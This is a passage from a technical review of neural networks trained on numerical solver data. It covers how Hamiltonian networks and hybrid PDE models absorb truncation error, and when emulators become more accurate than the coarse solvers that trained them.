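| Unrestricted network | Euler | Leapfrog | 1.27 |
| Hamiltonian network | Euler | Leapfrog | 1.76 |

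The leapfrog-trained Hamiltonian network had a little over half the error of the true equations. A version trained on single steps also had a lower error than the true equations, at 0.35, although the true equations' errors varied widely (standard deviation 0.18). Chen and colleagues attribute this to the network learning an equation whose leapfrog solution is close to the true motion. The two Euler-trained networks in the table fit this explanation, since both did worse when tested with the more accurate solver.

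The compensation can only have been partial, though, because a sum K(p) + V(q) cannot represent a term that depends on both position and momentum. Leapfrog's first correction to the energy includes such a term under gravity, since it multiplies the momenta by second derivatives of the potential, which change with position. The network's advantage is also limited to the large step. With a small enough step, the true equations would give a nearly exact solution, at least over short runs, while the network would keep whatever distortion it had learned.

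### Recovering the true energy

If the learned Hamiltonian differs from the true one by a known series, it should be possible to subtract the difference. Offen and Ober-Blöbaum turned this into a procedure called Symplectic Shadow Integration, which has four steps:

1. Choose a symplectic solver and a step size h that matches the spacing of the data.
2. Learn the Hamiltonian that reproduces the data when put through this solver.
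3. Predict new motion by applying the same solver, with the same h, to the learned Hamiltonian.
4. If the physical energy is of interest, compute it from the learned one with the solver's modified-energy series.

For the second step, they used Gaussian process regression, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions, instead of a neural network. Because the data include the states at both ends of every time step, the solver's rule becomes a set of linear equations for the unknown Hamiltonian, which the program can solve by least squares without estimating rates of change.

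The fourth step works because the solver shifts whatever energy it receives. Put through the solver, the learned Hamiltonian H̄ produces the true motion, so its modified energy must be the true energy:

H = H̄ − (h/2)(∂H̄/∂q)(∂H̄/∂p) + terms of size h².

For the spring at h = 0.1, the learned function is 0.5017(p² + q²) + 0.0502pq. Subtracting the first correction leaves 0.4992(p² + q²) − 0.0003pq. Adding the next term in the series gives 0.50001(p² + q²) + 0.0001pq, which is very close to the true ½(p² + q²).

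Offen and Ober-Blöbaum tested the procedure on a pendulum, using symplectic Euler with 160 training pairs and a large time step of 0.3. The predicted path was visually indistinguishable from the reference solution. With 700 pairs, the energy error stayed within a band of about 4 × 10⁻⁷, and they estimate that symplectic Euler with the true equations would need a time step 10,000 times smaller to match this. Much of that factor reflects the inaccuracy of a first-order method, and with the second-order implicit midpoint rule the factor was about nine. Using the 160-pair model and corrections up to h², the procedure's fourth step recovered an energy whose difference from the true energy had a standard deviation of at most 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ across the training region.

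Their other system was the Hénon–Heiles model, which describes a star moving around the centre of a galaxy. They started the star with an energy 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ from the escape threshold, on an orbit that should remain bound forever. When they applied symplectic Euler to the true equations with a step of 0.1, the energy varied by about 0.03 and the computed star escaped. With the learned Hamiltonian, the energy stayed within a band of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ up to t = 50,000 and the star stayed bound. Offen and Ober-Blöbaum acknowledge that a later escape remains possible, because that band is wider than the initial distance from the threshold. They also fitted a Gaussian process directly to the flow map, with no Hamiltonian, and in that model the star steadily lost energy and sank to the centre.

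In *Symplectic Neural Networks for learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians*, Choudhary, Kungurtsev and colleagues (2026) applied the same correction to neural networks for energies that need not split into K(p) + V(q). They used the implicit midpoint rule, whose first correction term is of order h². In a test on the spring with h = 0.1, they replaced the network with a quadratic polynomial, which can represent the true energy exactly. Training gave coefficients of 0.500420 for q² and 0.500415 for p², close to the 0.500417 that a perfect fit requires. The correction changed them to 0.500002 and 0.499997, about a hundred times closer to the true value of 0.5.

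The correction made little difference with actual networks. Choudhary and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on noiseless data from four systems. The average error in the learned energy fell by about 1 per cent for a particle in a double-well potential and by less for a coupled oscillator and the Hénon–Heiles model. It did not fall measurably for two bodies attracting each other by gravity. They attribute the small effect to the networks' approximation error, which was much larger than the solver's shift. The midpoint rule changes the spring's energy by only 0.08 per cent at this step, whereas symplectic Euler makes it vary by 5 per cent.

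### Conservation as a criterion

*Learning Neural Hamiltonian Dynamics*, a 2022 overview of the field, attributes the faster training and better generalization of Hamiltonian networks to conservation. But conservation is weak evidence that a network has found the physical energy, because a Hamiltonian network conserves its output whatever function it has learned.

Choudhary and colleagues trained a network on slightly noisy data from a two-body system. Its loss on short trajectories fell to about 10⁻⁷, but its learned energy was wrong by about 0.1 over most of the states they plotted and by about 1 where the bodies came close together. They conclude that short trajectories only weakly constrain the energy function as a whole.

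Conservation is more informative in an unrestricted network, since nothing in the design forces it. But if a symplectic solver generated the training data, the data already conserve a shifted energy. For example, if a model with an accurate solver perfectly fits spring data from symplectic Euler at h = 0.1, it learns a law that conserves p² + q² − 0.1pq at every small step size. The model therefore passes both the convergence test and a test on held-out data from the same program. Only a check of the physical energy shows that it varies by 5 per cent.

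A Hamiltonian network could conserve the physical energy exactly and still get the motion wrong, because conservation restricts the path but not the speed along it. If the network learned the square of the spring's energy, its motion would stay on the correct circles and conserve p² + q² exactly. But the frequency would be proportional to the energy, so wide swings would take less time than narrow ones, when for this spring they take the same time.

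A defender of the criterion can reply that a user who knows the solver and the step size can use a formula to convert the shifted energy into the true one, so the two are equally informative. When the data are exact and the model uses a symplectic solver, this conversion is the fourth step of Offen and Ober-Blöbaum's procedure. When the data come from a solver and the model uses an accurate one, the conversion uses the inverse series, whose first correction has the opposite sign. For the spring, the user can also check the effect of the update order. Symplectic Euler conserves p² + q² + hpq when it updates position before momentum, so a cross term that changes sign with the order of the updates comes from the solver.

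This reply is convincing if the solver is symplectic and its step is known, fixed, and small enough for the first few corrections to be accurate. The network's own error must also be smaller than the shift, or removing the shift will hardly improve the result, as Choudhary and colleagues found. A user who downloads a dataset without its solver settings can still train a network that conserves energy well, but has no formula for converting the learned energy into the physical one.

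## Networks that absorb truncation error in two wave equations

The solver errors discussed so far came from finite time steps. A network can also learn errors caused by the spatial grid, the best known of which is numerical viscosity.

### Numerical viscosity

Take a dye that a stream carries along at speed 1 without spreading. Its concentration u obeys u_t + u_x = 0, where the subscripts stand for derivatives in time and position. The first-order upwind method estimates the slope at each grid point from that point and its upstream neighbour, as (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)/h, where h is now the grid spacing. With explicit Euler steps of length Δt, the new value at point i is

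uᵢ − C(uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), with C = Δt/h.

C is the Courant number, the fraction of a grid cell that the dye crosses in one step. If C is 0.5, each new value is the average of the old values at the point and its upstream neighbour. The dye should move half a cell without changing shape, but the averaging also blurs it.

A Taylor expansion in time and space gives the modified equation:

u_t + u_x = (h/2)(1 − C)u_xx + smaller terms.

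The right-hand side describes diffusion, which is viscosity when u is a fluid's velocity. With h = 0.01 and C = 0.5, the coefficient is 0.0025. If the dye also diffuses physically, with a coefficient of 0.001, the two coefficients add, and fitting the equation to the solver's output gives about 0.0035. One unit of time after release, a small drop of dye has a standard deviation of 0.084 in the simulation instead of 0.045.

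*Sparse Identification of Truncation Errors* (Thaler, Paehler and Adams, 2019) recovers such terms on purpose. Some turbulence simulations use a solver's truncation error to model eddies too small for the grid, and the modified equation of a complicated scheme is impractical to derive by hand. The method works much like SINDy and estimates derivatives of the solver's output with eighth-order differences.

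For the upwind method on 300 grid points, they found the correct six terms among 210 candidates. Their estimate of the numerical viscosity, 0.00165 in this case, was accurate to better than one part in ten billion. For a second-order solver of the Burgers equation, which describes a simple fluid, they found all eight terms in their library to within 0.3 per cent. But for the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes shallow-water waves, they found seven terms with errors of up to 35 per cent.

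These results needed noise-free data and carefully chosen starting shapes. A sine wave would not have worked, because its second derivative is proportional to the wave itself, so the regression could not separate u_xx from u. Thaler and colleagues also found that if the library lacks an important term, the regression often replaces it with a combination of wrong ones. A neural network they tried, which fits the equation's coefficients, recovered only the terms up to the third derivative, which would still include the largest error, the numerical viscosity.

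### A network in place of one term

*What You See is Not What You Get* (Mohan, Chattopadhyay and Miller, 2024) studies models that keep the known terms of an equation and use a network for an unknown one. Many researchers trust such models more than networks that predict everything, because the known terms constrain the network.

Their first example was the Burgers equation,

u_t + u u_x = ν u_xx,

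in which fast fluid catches up with slow fluid to form steep fronts, and the viscosity ν smooths them. (Mohan and colleagues print the term u u_x with the opposite sign. Their solver would have been unstable with that sign, so they presumably computed the standard form.) The network replaced the viscosity term.

The training data came from a single run of 50 time steps of 0.01 on 100 grid points, with h = 0.063 and ν = 0.03. The fluid started with u = 2 in the left half of the domain and u = 0 in the right half. The solver used a backward difference for u_x, which is the upwind choice when u is positive, and a sixth-order central difference for u_xx. Mohan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the known term. The matched model computed u_x with the same backward difference as the data, and the mismatched model used a sixth-order central difference.

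What each network had to learn depends on the errors of these differences. The paper's formula for a central second derivative uses the points i−2, i−1 and i, which makes it one-sided, with a first-order error of −h u_xxx. Taylor expansions of the standard formulas give:

| Derivative | Formula | Value, to leading error |
|---|---|---|
| First, backward | (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)/h | u_x − (h/2)u_xx |
| First, sixth-order central | (−uᵢ₋₃ + 9uᵢ₋₂ − 45uᵢ₋₁ + 45uᵢ₊₁ − 9uᵢ₊₂ + uᵢ₊₃)/60h | u_x + (h⁶/140) × seventh derivative |
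| Second, second-order central | (uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁)/h² | u_xx + (h²/12)u_xxxx |
| Third, second-order central | (uᵢ₊₂ − 2uᵢ₊₁ + 2uᵢ₋₁ − uᵢ₋₂)/2h³ | u_xxx + (h²/4)u_xxxxx |

Only the backward difference has an error that acts as ordinary viscosity. With accurate time stepping the factor (1 − C) drops out, so using the backward difference for u u_x adds a numerical viscosity of uh/2. Where u = 2 this is 0.063, about twice the true viscosity. The next table shows how much viscosity is left for the network to supply where u = 2, as long as the solution is smooth on the scale of the grid.

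| Data | Difference for u_x in the model | Viscosity the network must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-difference solver | Backward | 0.030 |
| Backward-difference solver | Sixth-order central | 0.093 |
| Exact solution | Backward | −0.033 |
| Exact solution | Sixth-order central | 0.030 |

The first two rows describe Mohan and colleagues' experiments. In the matched model, the two truncation errors cancel, as they did when an Euler model learned the spring's true law from Euler data. In the mismatched model, a network that fits the data learns a viscosity about three times the true value.

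The mismatched model produced large unphysical oscillations even on its own training run. Mohan and colleagues then tested both models with starting heights from 3 to 15. Both models' errors grew with the height, but the mismatched model's grew much faster. At a height of 10, the matched model misplaced the front but predicted the rest of the profile fairly well, while the mismatched model oscillated across the whole domain. At 13, the mismatched model blew up, while the matched model still reproduced the main features.

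The second example was the geophysical Korteweg–de Vries equation, a model of tsunamis near the equator:

u_t = (ω₀ − (3/2)u)u_x − (1/6)u_xxx.

The constant ω₀ represents the Earth's rotation. The third derivative causes dispersion, so waves of different lengths travel at different speeds. This time the network replaced the whole first term, and the models differed in how they computed the third derivative. The data and the matched model used a second-order central difference, and the mismatched model used a sixth-order one. Step-by-step training was too unstable, so training compared only the final state, after 100 steps.

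The training run started from the wave 5 sin(x/c) with c = 2.5, and the tests used seven other values of c between 1.5 and 5. On the training run, the matched model was nearly perfect, while the mismatched model added unphysical ripples. Both models did worse at the other values of c, and the mismatched model had the larger error throughout.

The mismatched network has to supply an extra term of −(h²/24)u_xxxxx, which is small for long waves. The term is about 0.015 per cent of the dispersion term for the starting wave and about 10 per cent for ripples ten grid points long.

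### Can matching errors explain good extrapolation?

Mohan and colleagues argue that when such a model extrapolates well, it is probably because its truncation error matches the one in the data. Subtracting the model's known terms from the equation that the data follow leaves the missing physical term plus the difference between the two truncation errors. If the model uses the scheme that produced the data, this difference is zero for every state, including states far from the training data. If the schemes differ, the network has to learn this difference too, which consists of high derivatives of the solution. These derivatives depend on the starting state, so a network trained from one starting state may learn values that are wrong for another. Users often don't know which scheme produced their data, and Mohan and colleagues warn that datasets combining output from several solvers could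 mislead a network in the same way.

The algebra is sound, but the matched network may well have learned the right term for the right reason, because matching leaves it with the true viscosity to learn, as the first row of the table shows. The model's prediction as a whole would still be wrong, because the backward difference adds a viscosity of 0.063. The test data contain the same error, so comparing the prediction with them cannot reveal it. A more direct test would have compared the network's output with ν u_xx, but Mohan and colleagues judged the models by their predictions and their stability.

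The experiments are also weaker evidence than the algebra, because the two Burgers models differ in damping as well as in whether their errors match. The backward difference damps disturbances, more strongly as u grows. At a height of 13 its numerical viscosity is 0.41, about 14 times the true value, which could keep the model stable even if the network's contribution were poor. The central difference provides no such damping. To separate the two effects, one could train a model with a backward difference on data from a central scheme, so that the errors would be mismatched but the model would still be damped. Mohan and colleagues write that other combinations of schemes gave similar results, but they don't show those results.

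High-order central differences also have trouble with steep fronts. As a rule of thumb, central schemes tend to oscillate when the cell Reynolds number, uh/ν, exceeds about 2. It was about 4 in the training run and 27 at a height of 13. Mohan and colleagues report checking all combinations of schemes for intrinsic instability, but a stable scheme can still produce ripples at a front thinner than a grid cell. The time step is a less likely cause. A fixed step of 0.01 would have made the backward-difference solver unstable at heights of about 8 and above, so the program must have taken shorter steps in those tests.

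The network was also trained on a single run, in which a front of height 2 moved at speed 1 and so should have crossed only about eight grid cells. At a height of 13 the front should move 6.5 times as fast, into parts of the grid where the network's training inputs had always been zero. The network was fully connected, with separate weights for each grid point, so nothing in its design would transfer what it had learned at one location to another. Its hidden neurons also have bounded outputs, while the true viscosity term grows in proportion to u for a given shape. These limits would hurt extrapolation even with perfect data. Mohan and colleagues chose a single run to isolate the effect of the starting state, and point out that simulations that need a lot of computing often provide only a few runs.

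The starting waves for the second equation raise a similar problem. At c = 2.5, exactly one wavelength fits into the domain of length 5π, but none of the test values gives a whole number. If the domain is periodic, as the layout of the grid suggests, six of the seven test waves start with a jump at the boundary and the seventh starts with a kink. Dispersion quickly turns a jump into short ripples, on which the two schemes differ most. The tests therefore changed the smoothness of the starting wave as well as its length.

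None of this explains why the mismatched models did worse on the training runs. The choice of scheme clearly mattered there, possibly because the mismatched network was harder to train.

### Eigenvalues as a warning

Mohan and colleagues also looked for a way to predict failure without a reference solution. They computed the model's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in the current state alters the next one. If its largest eigenvalue has a magnitude above 1, some small disturbances grow and can, over repeated steps, make the prediction fail.

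On the Burgers training run, the matched model's largest eigenvalue stayed at about 1 until the end. The mismatched model's eigenvalues lay on the boundary at first, moved past it by t = 0.15 to 0.25, and jumped around t = 0.2. With a starting height of 10, both models had eigenvalues above 1, and the mismatched model's largest eigenvalue grew to more than twice the matched model's.

For the Korteweg–de Vries models, the Jacobian covered all 100 steps at once, so eigenvalues well above 1 were expected even for the true equation. At the training value of c, the largest eigenvalue was about 20 for the matched model and 60 for the mismatched one. At c = 4.5, the largest eigenvalues were about 25 and 100, and at c = 5 the mismatched model's reached about 300. Mohan and colleagues also computed the eigenvalues for the true equation, and the matched model's were closer to these than the mismatched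 model's.

Eigenvalues can therefore show that a model is about to become unstable, but they are a poor test of whether it has learned the law. A network that supplied a viscosity of 0.093 instead of the correct 0.03 would damp disturbances more strongly. This would tend to make its eigenvalues smaller, so it would look more stable than a network that had learned the right law.

### Measuring what the model learned

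Learning truncation error can also be the goal. *Solver-in-the-Loop* (Um et al., 2020) trained networks to correct a coarse solver so that it matched simulations that were typically four times finer. This worked because discretization errors follow regular patterns. The corrections were most accurate when the solver was part of the training, so that the training states included the effects of earlier corrections. The coarse and fine simulations typically used the same numerical method. Mohan and colleagues, by contrast, presented their study as a test of changing the method while keeping the grid fixed.

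Two papers from October 2026 measure the learned error more directly. Flouris (2026), in *Structure-preserving fidelity diagnostics for partial differential equations*, fitted formulas that predict u_t from the values at nearby grid points. These formulas are simpler than neural networks, and finding their best coefficients doesn't require iterative training. One of the Burgers solvers added an artificial viscosity of 0.01636 to the true 0.04, and the formula fitted to its data had an excess viscosity of 0.01631.

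This formula and two others, fitted to more accurate solvers, had losses within a factor of 1.7 of one another on held-out data from their own solvers. Against an accurate solution, the formula with excess viscosity had 71 times the error of the best one. Flouris used a grid fine enough for a cell Reynolds number of about 1, because on coarser grids all the schemes become inaccurate, which makes the held-out losses differ. The objection about steep fronts therefore does not apply to this result. Recovery of the viscosity was less consistent for a true upwind solver, whose viscosity changes with the size of u. The formula could represent only an average viscosity, and it recovered between 77 and 145 per cent of the predicted average.

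Patel (2026), in *The Symbol of the Surrogate*, found the same effect in neural networks. In the main experiment, Patel trained two kinds of network on 4,000 random profiles to predict one solver step of the dye equation at a Courant number of 0.5. One was a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring grid points, and the other was a Fourier neural operator, which acts on waves across the whole domain.

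The upwind solver shrinks the half of the waves on the grid with the shortest wavelengths to an average of 0.395 of their height per step, and both networks trained on its output did the same. The Crank–Nicolson solver preserves the height of these waves but delays them by an average of 0.824 radians per step. Networks trained on its output delayed them by 0.824 and 0.825 radians. When Patel trained the Fourier network on exact data, it preserved 0.999 of the height and delayed the waves by 0.001 radians. The network could therefore represent the true law, and it learned the solvers' errors because they were in the data.

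These tests used random profiles and single steps, so they avoid the problems of a single training run and of errors that build up over time. *Neural Emulator Superiority* (Koehler and Thuerey, 2025) examines cases where a network becomes more accurate than the solver that produced its training data, but Patel's networks did not under ordinary training.

Patel also tested convolutional networks on the Burgers equation with a steady driving force. After one prediction, the network trained on upwind data was about 5 times closer to its own solver than to an accurate reference, and the one trained on central-difference data was about 27 times closer. After long runs, all the networks had smoothed away too much fine detail, and the differences between solvers were no longer visible. This is a reason for caution about Mohan and colleagues' Burgers results, which come from 50-step runs of networks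 trained on three steps at a time.

In the dye experiment, the error learned from the solver was easy to remove. Patel scored this error from 0 (none) to 1 (the solver's full error). Further training on 25 exact examples reduced the score of the upwind-trained convolutional network from 1.000 to 0.008. The network was still inaccurate because its design could not represent the exact motion well. Even with 4,000 exact examples, its mean squared error stayed at 0.0035, about the same as that of a network trained only on exact data.

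## Emulators more accurate than the solver that trained them

The networks trained on solver output in the previous section copied its errors, in some cases almost exactly. This suggests that an emulator trained only on a coarse solver's output can at best match that solver. *Neural Emulator Superiority* presents counterexamples. Koehler and Thuerey trained emulators on data from coarse solvers alone, and some of these emulators came closer to an accurate reference solution than the solvers did. (Koehler also wrote the thesis discussed earlier, which spells the name Köhler.)

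### The superiority ratio

Suppose an emulator, its training solver and a reference solution all start from the same state. After t steps, the superiority ratio is

ξ(t) = average error of the emulator / average error of the training solver,

with both errors measured against the reference. A perfect copy of the solver has a ratio of 1 at every step. A ratio below 1 means that the emulator is more accurate than the solver, though both may still be badly wrong.

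Koehler and Thuerey distinguish two kinds of superiority. State-space superiority comes from testing on states unlike those in the training data, and it can appear after a single step. Autoregressive superiority appears only when the emulator runs on its own predictions, so the ratio of its error to the solver's is at least 1 after one step and falls below 1 later. The ratio also depends on the error measure, so the same emulator can be more accurate than the solver by one measure and not by another.

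### One wave, worked through

The simplest example is a formula with two adjustable coefficients, applied to the dye equation, u_t + u_x = 0. Let the dye cross three grid cells per step, which is γ₁ = −3 in the paper's notation. The explicit upwind method is unstable at this step size, so the training solver is the implicit upwind method, which uses the slope at the end of the step. On a long grid, its new value at point i is

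¼uᵢ + (3/16)uᵢ₋₁ + (9/64)uᵢ₋₂ + …,

where each weight is three quarters of the one before. The dye moves three cells on average, which is correct, but a single step also spreads a small drop to a standard deviation of about 3.5 cells.

The emulator uses only the point itself and its upstream neighbour, so its new value is θ₀uᵢ + θ₁uᵢ₋₁. Both rules turn a sine wave into another sine wave of the same length, with a new height and position. We can therefore describe each rule by one complex multiplier per wavelength. Let φ, the relative mode, be the number of waves per grid cell, and let E = e^(−2πiφ), which represents a shift by one cell. The multipliers are

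exact: E³, solver: 1/(4 − 3E), emulator: θ₀ + θ₁E.

Suppose the training data contain only waves 20 cells long, so φ = 0.05. The emulator's two coefficients can match the solver's multiplier exactly at this wavelength, with θ₀ ≈ −0.785 and θ₁ ≈ 1.380. The training error is then zero, but the solver and the emulator both shrink the wave to 0.68 of its height in each step, while the true wave keeps its height.

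Now test the emulator on waves five cells long, at φ = 0.2. The true height stays at 1.

| Steps | Solver's height | Emulator's height | Ratio of height errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.238 | 1.360 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.057 | 1.850 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 2.516 | 1.54 |

After one step, the emulator's wave height is off by 0.36 and the solver's by 0.76. But the emulator amplifies the wave by a factor of 1.36 per step, so by the third step it is less accurate than the solver. The solver's height error cannot exceed 1, because at worst the solver erases the wave.

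These figures also don't account for the wave's position. If we measure the full distance between the complex multipliers, the emulator is worse than the solver from the first step, with an error of 1.95 against 1.24. For waves ten cells long, the emulator is better by this measure after one step (0.66 against 0.87) but slightly worse after two.

The emulator's advantage in height at φ = 0.2 depends on the solver's error in the training data. If the same formula had been trained on exact data for 20-cell waves, it would amplify the five-cell wave by a factor of 2.72 per step, and its height error would be more than twice the solver's. The solver's damping in the training data partly cancels the formula's tendency to amplify short waves. Koehler and Thuerey report that exact training data make superiority stronger, so this case does not follow the general pattern.

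For this formula, they found that the emulator was more accurate than the solver mainly on waves shorter than the training wave, and only when the dye moved far enough per step. They also proved that when the data contain one wavelength, a common physics-informed method, which penalises violations of the solver's discrete equation, gives the same coefficients as training without the penalty.

### Diffusion and unfinished solves

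For the diffusion equation, the emulator can stay more accurate than the solver that trained it. The emulator has the form of the standard explicit method and multiplies each wave by 1 − θ(1 − cos 2πφ). The explicit method would set θ equal to γ₂, a number proportional to the diffusion coefficient and the time step, but here θ is learned from the data of an implicit solver, which damps short waves too little.

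Köhler illustrates this with γ₂ = 0.5 and training waves at φ = 0.15, for which the fitted θ is 0.415. In one step, a wave four cells long should shrink to 0.540 of its height. The solver gives 0.667 and the emulator 0.585, so the emulator has about a third of the solver's error. Each step multiplies the height by the same factor, and the emulator's factor lies between the true one and the solver's, so the emulator remains more accurate than the solver on this wave however long the run.

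On waves 20 cells long, however, the emulator's error is about eight times the solver's, though both are small. For long waves, θ acts as the diffusion coefficient, and the emulator's error reflects a fitted value that is 17 per cent too low.

The third example is the Poisson equation, −u″ = f, which gives, for instance, the electric potential produced by a distribution of charge. Solving it involves no time steps, and the main error in the data comes from stopping an iterative solver early. The solver corrects short waves faster than long ones. After ten iterations, a wave ten cells long has reached 88 per cent of its final height, but a wave 50 cells long has reached less than 8 per cent.

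The emulator's formula contains the finite-difference relation between wavelength and height, and training adjusts only an overall factor. If the emulator learns a factor of 0.88 from the ten-cell wave, it also gives about 88 per cent of the correct height for the 50-cell wave. In this case, the emulator is more accurate than the solver mostly on waves longer than those in its training data.

### Neural networks on the dye equation

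Koehler and Thuerey then trained neural networks, each with about 30,000 parameters:

- a plain convolutional network
- a dilated residual network, a convolutional network whose filters skip grid points to reach further
- a Fourier neural operator
- a transformer

Each network learned from 300 single solver steps on a 100-point grid. The starting state was always one wave spanning the whole grid.

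The first tests used the same kind of wave and ran for 50 steps. The training solver was either the implicit method at three cells per step or the explicit method at 0.9 cells per step (γ₁ = −0.9). In both cases, nearly all the networks were no more accurate than the solver at first but became more accurate later in the run. This happened with the explicit solver even though the linear formula cannot improve on it. The formula has the same form as that solver, so training recovers the solver's coefficients.

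A network that copied the solver perfectly in every state would keep a ratio of 1, so the improvement must come from copying errors that happen to bring the prediction closer to the truth. The implicit solver loses 69 per cent of the wave's height over 50 steps, while the explicit solver loses less than 1 per cent, so the improvement on the explicit solver must have been small in absolute terms.

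The training data also contain only first steps. As a wave shrinks during a run, its height may leave the range covered in training, even though the training data include its shape. Some of the apparent autoregressive superiority could then come from how the emulator behaves on states outside its training data, a confusion Köhler warned about.

In a third test, networks trained on the single wave had to predict mixtures of the first five modes. Koehler and Thuerey report that only the plain convolutional network generalized as well as the linear formula, while networks whose output at each point depends on the whole grid had limited success. They attribute the convolutional network's success to its local design, which makes it harder for the network to copy the solver's long-range errors.

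This explanation was tested by varying the convolutional network's reach, the number of cells it could use in each direction. With a reach of one cell, its error after ten steps was 3.6 times the solver's. The ratio was lowest, at 0.73, with a reach of four cells, and rose to 0.82 with a reach of 11. This fits the physics, since the dye moves three cells per step. A network with a shorter reach can't reproduce that movement, while one with a longer reach can copy more of the solver's smearing.

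The division between local and global networks is less clear in the paper's other results. A Fourier neural operator with 12 active modes, the number used in the main experiment, also reached a ratio of 0.88 after ten steps. With only two active modes it reached 0.59, better than any of the convolutional networks. In both follow-up experiments, no network had a ratio below 1.0 after one step. Although the test states were new, this counts as autoregressive superiority under the paper's definition.

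### The Burgers equation with an unconverged solver

In the Burgers equation, the fluid's velocity determines how fast the velocity pattern itself moves. An implicit solver must therefore find the new velocity by repeated approximation, solving a linear system in each round. Koehler and Thuerey's training solver stopped after one round, while their reference continued until the remaining mismatch fell below 10⁻⁵. The two solutions differ most when a steep front forms, which the training solver moves at the wrong speed.

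The main experiment used a UNet, a convolutional network that also processes coarser copies of the field. It trained on 500 examples of the first step, when the flow was still smooth, and then ran for 20 steps as fronts developed. Koehler and Thuerey later repeated the experiment with other networks. The table gives median superiority ratios over 30 training runs.

| Network | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 7 | Step 10 |
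|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilated residual | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Plain convolutional | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| UNet | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Fourier neural operator | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| Transformer | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.35 | 1.52 | 1.68 |

The UNet was more accurate than its training solver from the second step to the sixth. The transformer was never more accurate than the solver, although Köhler writes in the thesis that autoregressive superiority appeared in all the architectures tested.

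The effect also depended on a poor solver. When the training solver used two rounds instead of one, the UNet's best ratio was 0.97. With three rounds, the ratio never fell below 1.

The reference also has errors, because it uses the same 60-point grid and first-order differences as the training solver. The ratio therefore measures only how well the network corrects the error from stopping the iteration early. Both solvers apply differences directly to u u_x, which can misplace fronts that are too thin for the grid, and more iterations do not fix this. A network could therefore get closer to the reference without getting closer to the exact solution of the Burgers equation.

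### The law or a fortunate bias?

All these results have a similar explanation. Training makes the emulator match the solver on the training states, but a limited architecture can't reproduce the solver's error everywhere else. On other states, the emulator's behaviour depends on its bias, the kinds of rule its design favours. The emulator is more accurate than the solver wherever this bias happens to produce a smaller error than the solver's.

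In the linear examples, the emulator's greater accuracy looks more like luck than a result of learning the law. The two-coefficient dye formula multiplies a uniform concentration by θ₀ + θ₁, or 0.595, so about 40 per cent of the dye disappears in one step. Both the true law and the solver conserve all of the dye.

More varied training data also removed the advantage. Koehler and Thuerey tested the linear dye emulator on mode 5, and the ratio was 0.57 after training on mode 1 alone, 0.81 with modes 1 to 5, 1.10 with modes 1 to 10 and 2.30 with modes 1 to 20. If the emulator had been learning the law, training on more kinds of wave should not have made it less accurate.

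However, an architecture's bias can reflect something true about the physics. The dye equation is local and is the same at every point, whereas the implicit solver's smearing extends far upstream. A convolutional network with a short reach can represent the correct motion but not all of this smearing, so its advantage has a basis in the physics.

The spring from the earlier sections is a clearer case. Suppose a model that uses an accurate solver and can represent only quadratic Hamiltonians is trained on explicit Euler data at h = 0.1. The model can't represent the outward motion in these data, so if the data are spread evenly around the circle, its best fit captures only the rotation. After 100 steps, the Euler solution's amplitude is 64 per cent too large, while the model's is correct. The superiority ratio is about 0.05.

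This improvement holds for swings of any width, because the real spring does conserve energy. The model still copies the solver's other error, a frequency 0.3 per cent too low, since a Hamiltonian can represent a slower spring. (The Hamiltonian network that outperformed the true three-body equations is a different case, because it had accurate data and compensated for the solver inside the model.)

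An architecture can therefore remove only the errors that it can't represent. We have reason to trust the improvement when the architecture's restriction is also a property of the law, as energy conservation is for the spring. The two-coefficient formula doesn't meet this condition because it uses values from only one cell upstream, and no such formula can move every wave by three cells, as the law requires.

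### When networks copy and when they improve

These findings are compatible with the evidence that networks learn truncation error, including the study by Mohan and colleagues, which Koehler and Thuerey describe as related but contrasting. Patel's networks learned the solver's error because they could represent it and their training data contained it throughout the range of the tests. One of Patel's solvers was implicit, so using an implicit solver is not enough to make an emulator more accurate than the solver.

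An emulator is more likely to be more accurate than the solver that trained it when the training data cover a narrow range of states and the solver does worse on the test states. The solver's error must also be larger than the network's own. Both conditions held in the Burgers experiment, where training covered only smooth flow and the solver's error peaked later, as fronts formed. Over a longer run, the network's own errors can eventually outweigh the benefit, as the UNet's did after seven steps.

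Koehler and Thuerey suggest that such emulators could be useful in control systems that work near known trajectories and predict only a short way ahead. Using them this way requires knowing in advance where the emulator is more accurate than the solver, which they leave to future work.

Combining low-fidelity data with accurate data is more reliable than training on low-fidelity data alone. *Compute-optimal data scaling for neural surrogates via multi-fidelity training* (2026) reports more than 7,000 training runs on six problems, using low-fidelity data with errors from coarse grids and unfinished iterative solves. The best mixtures matched the accuracy of training on high-fidelity data alone, with up to 6.3 times less computing to generate the data. The network learns from the accurate examples what the coarse solver gets wrong, so the result does not depend only on the architecture's bias.

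### When the reference is wrong

As with the Euler oscillator, a benchmark that uses the training solver as its reference favours a network that copies the solver. In the diffusion example, it would penalise even a partial improvement on the solver. On waves four cells long, the error measured against the implicit solver is zero for a perfect copy, 0.081 for the fitted emulator, and would be 0.127 for an emulator that had learned the exact law. The benchmark would therefore rank the three in reverse order of physical accuracy.

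A more accurate reference avoids this problem only if its remaining errors are smaller than the differences between the networks. Exact solutions are best where they exist. For the Burgers equation, one could check the reference by refining its grid and time step as well as converging the iteration.

The results also depend on how many steps are tested. After one step of the Burgers experiment, all five networks had a ratio of 1.00, but by the tenth step their ratios ranged from 0.65 to 1.68. A benchmark that scored only single steps would have shown neither the improvement nor the transformer's failure.

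Koehler and Thuerey also point out that researchers could search for the starting states, error measures and run lengths that make the ratio fall below 1. Such a search could help explain the effect, but it could also overstate the emulator's accuracy, so a claim that an emulator is more accurate than its solver is more convincing if the researchers fixed the test conditions beforehand.

Even a fair accuracy test may compare the emulator with the wrong alternative. *Breakeven complexity* (2026) proposes counting how many solves an emulator must perform before it saves as much compute as was used to generate its data and train it. The savings are measured against a classical solver adjusted to have the same error as the emulator. An emulator that is more accurate than its training solver would therefore have to be compared with a more accurate version of that solver. In the Burgers experiment,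 that version might need only one or two more iterations per step.

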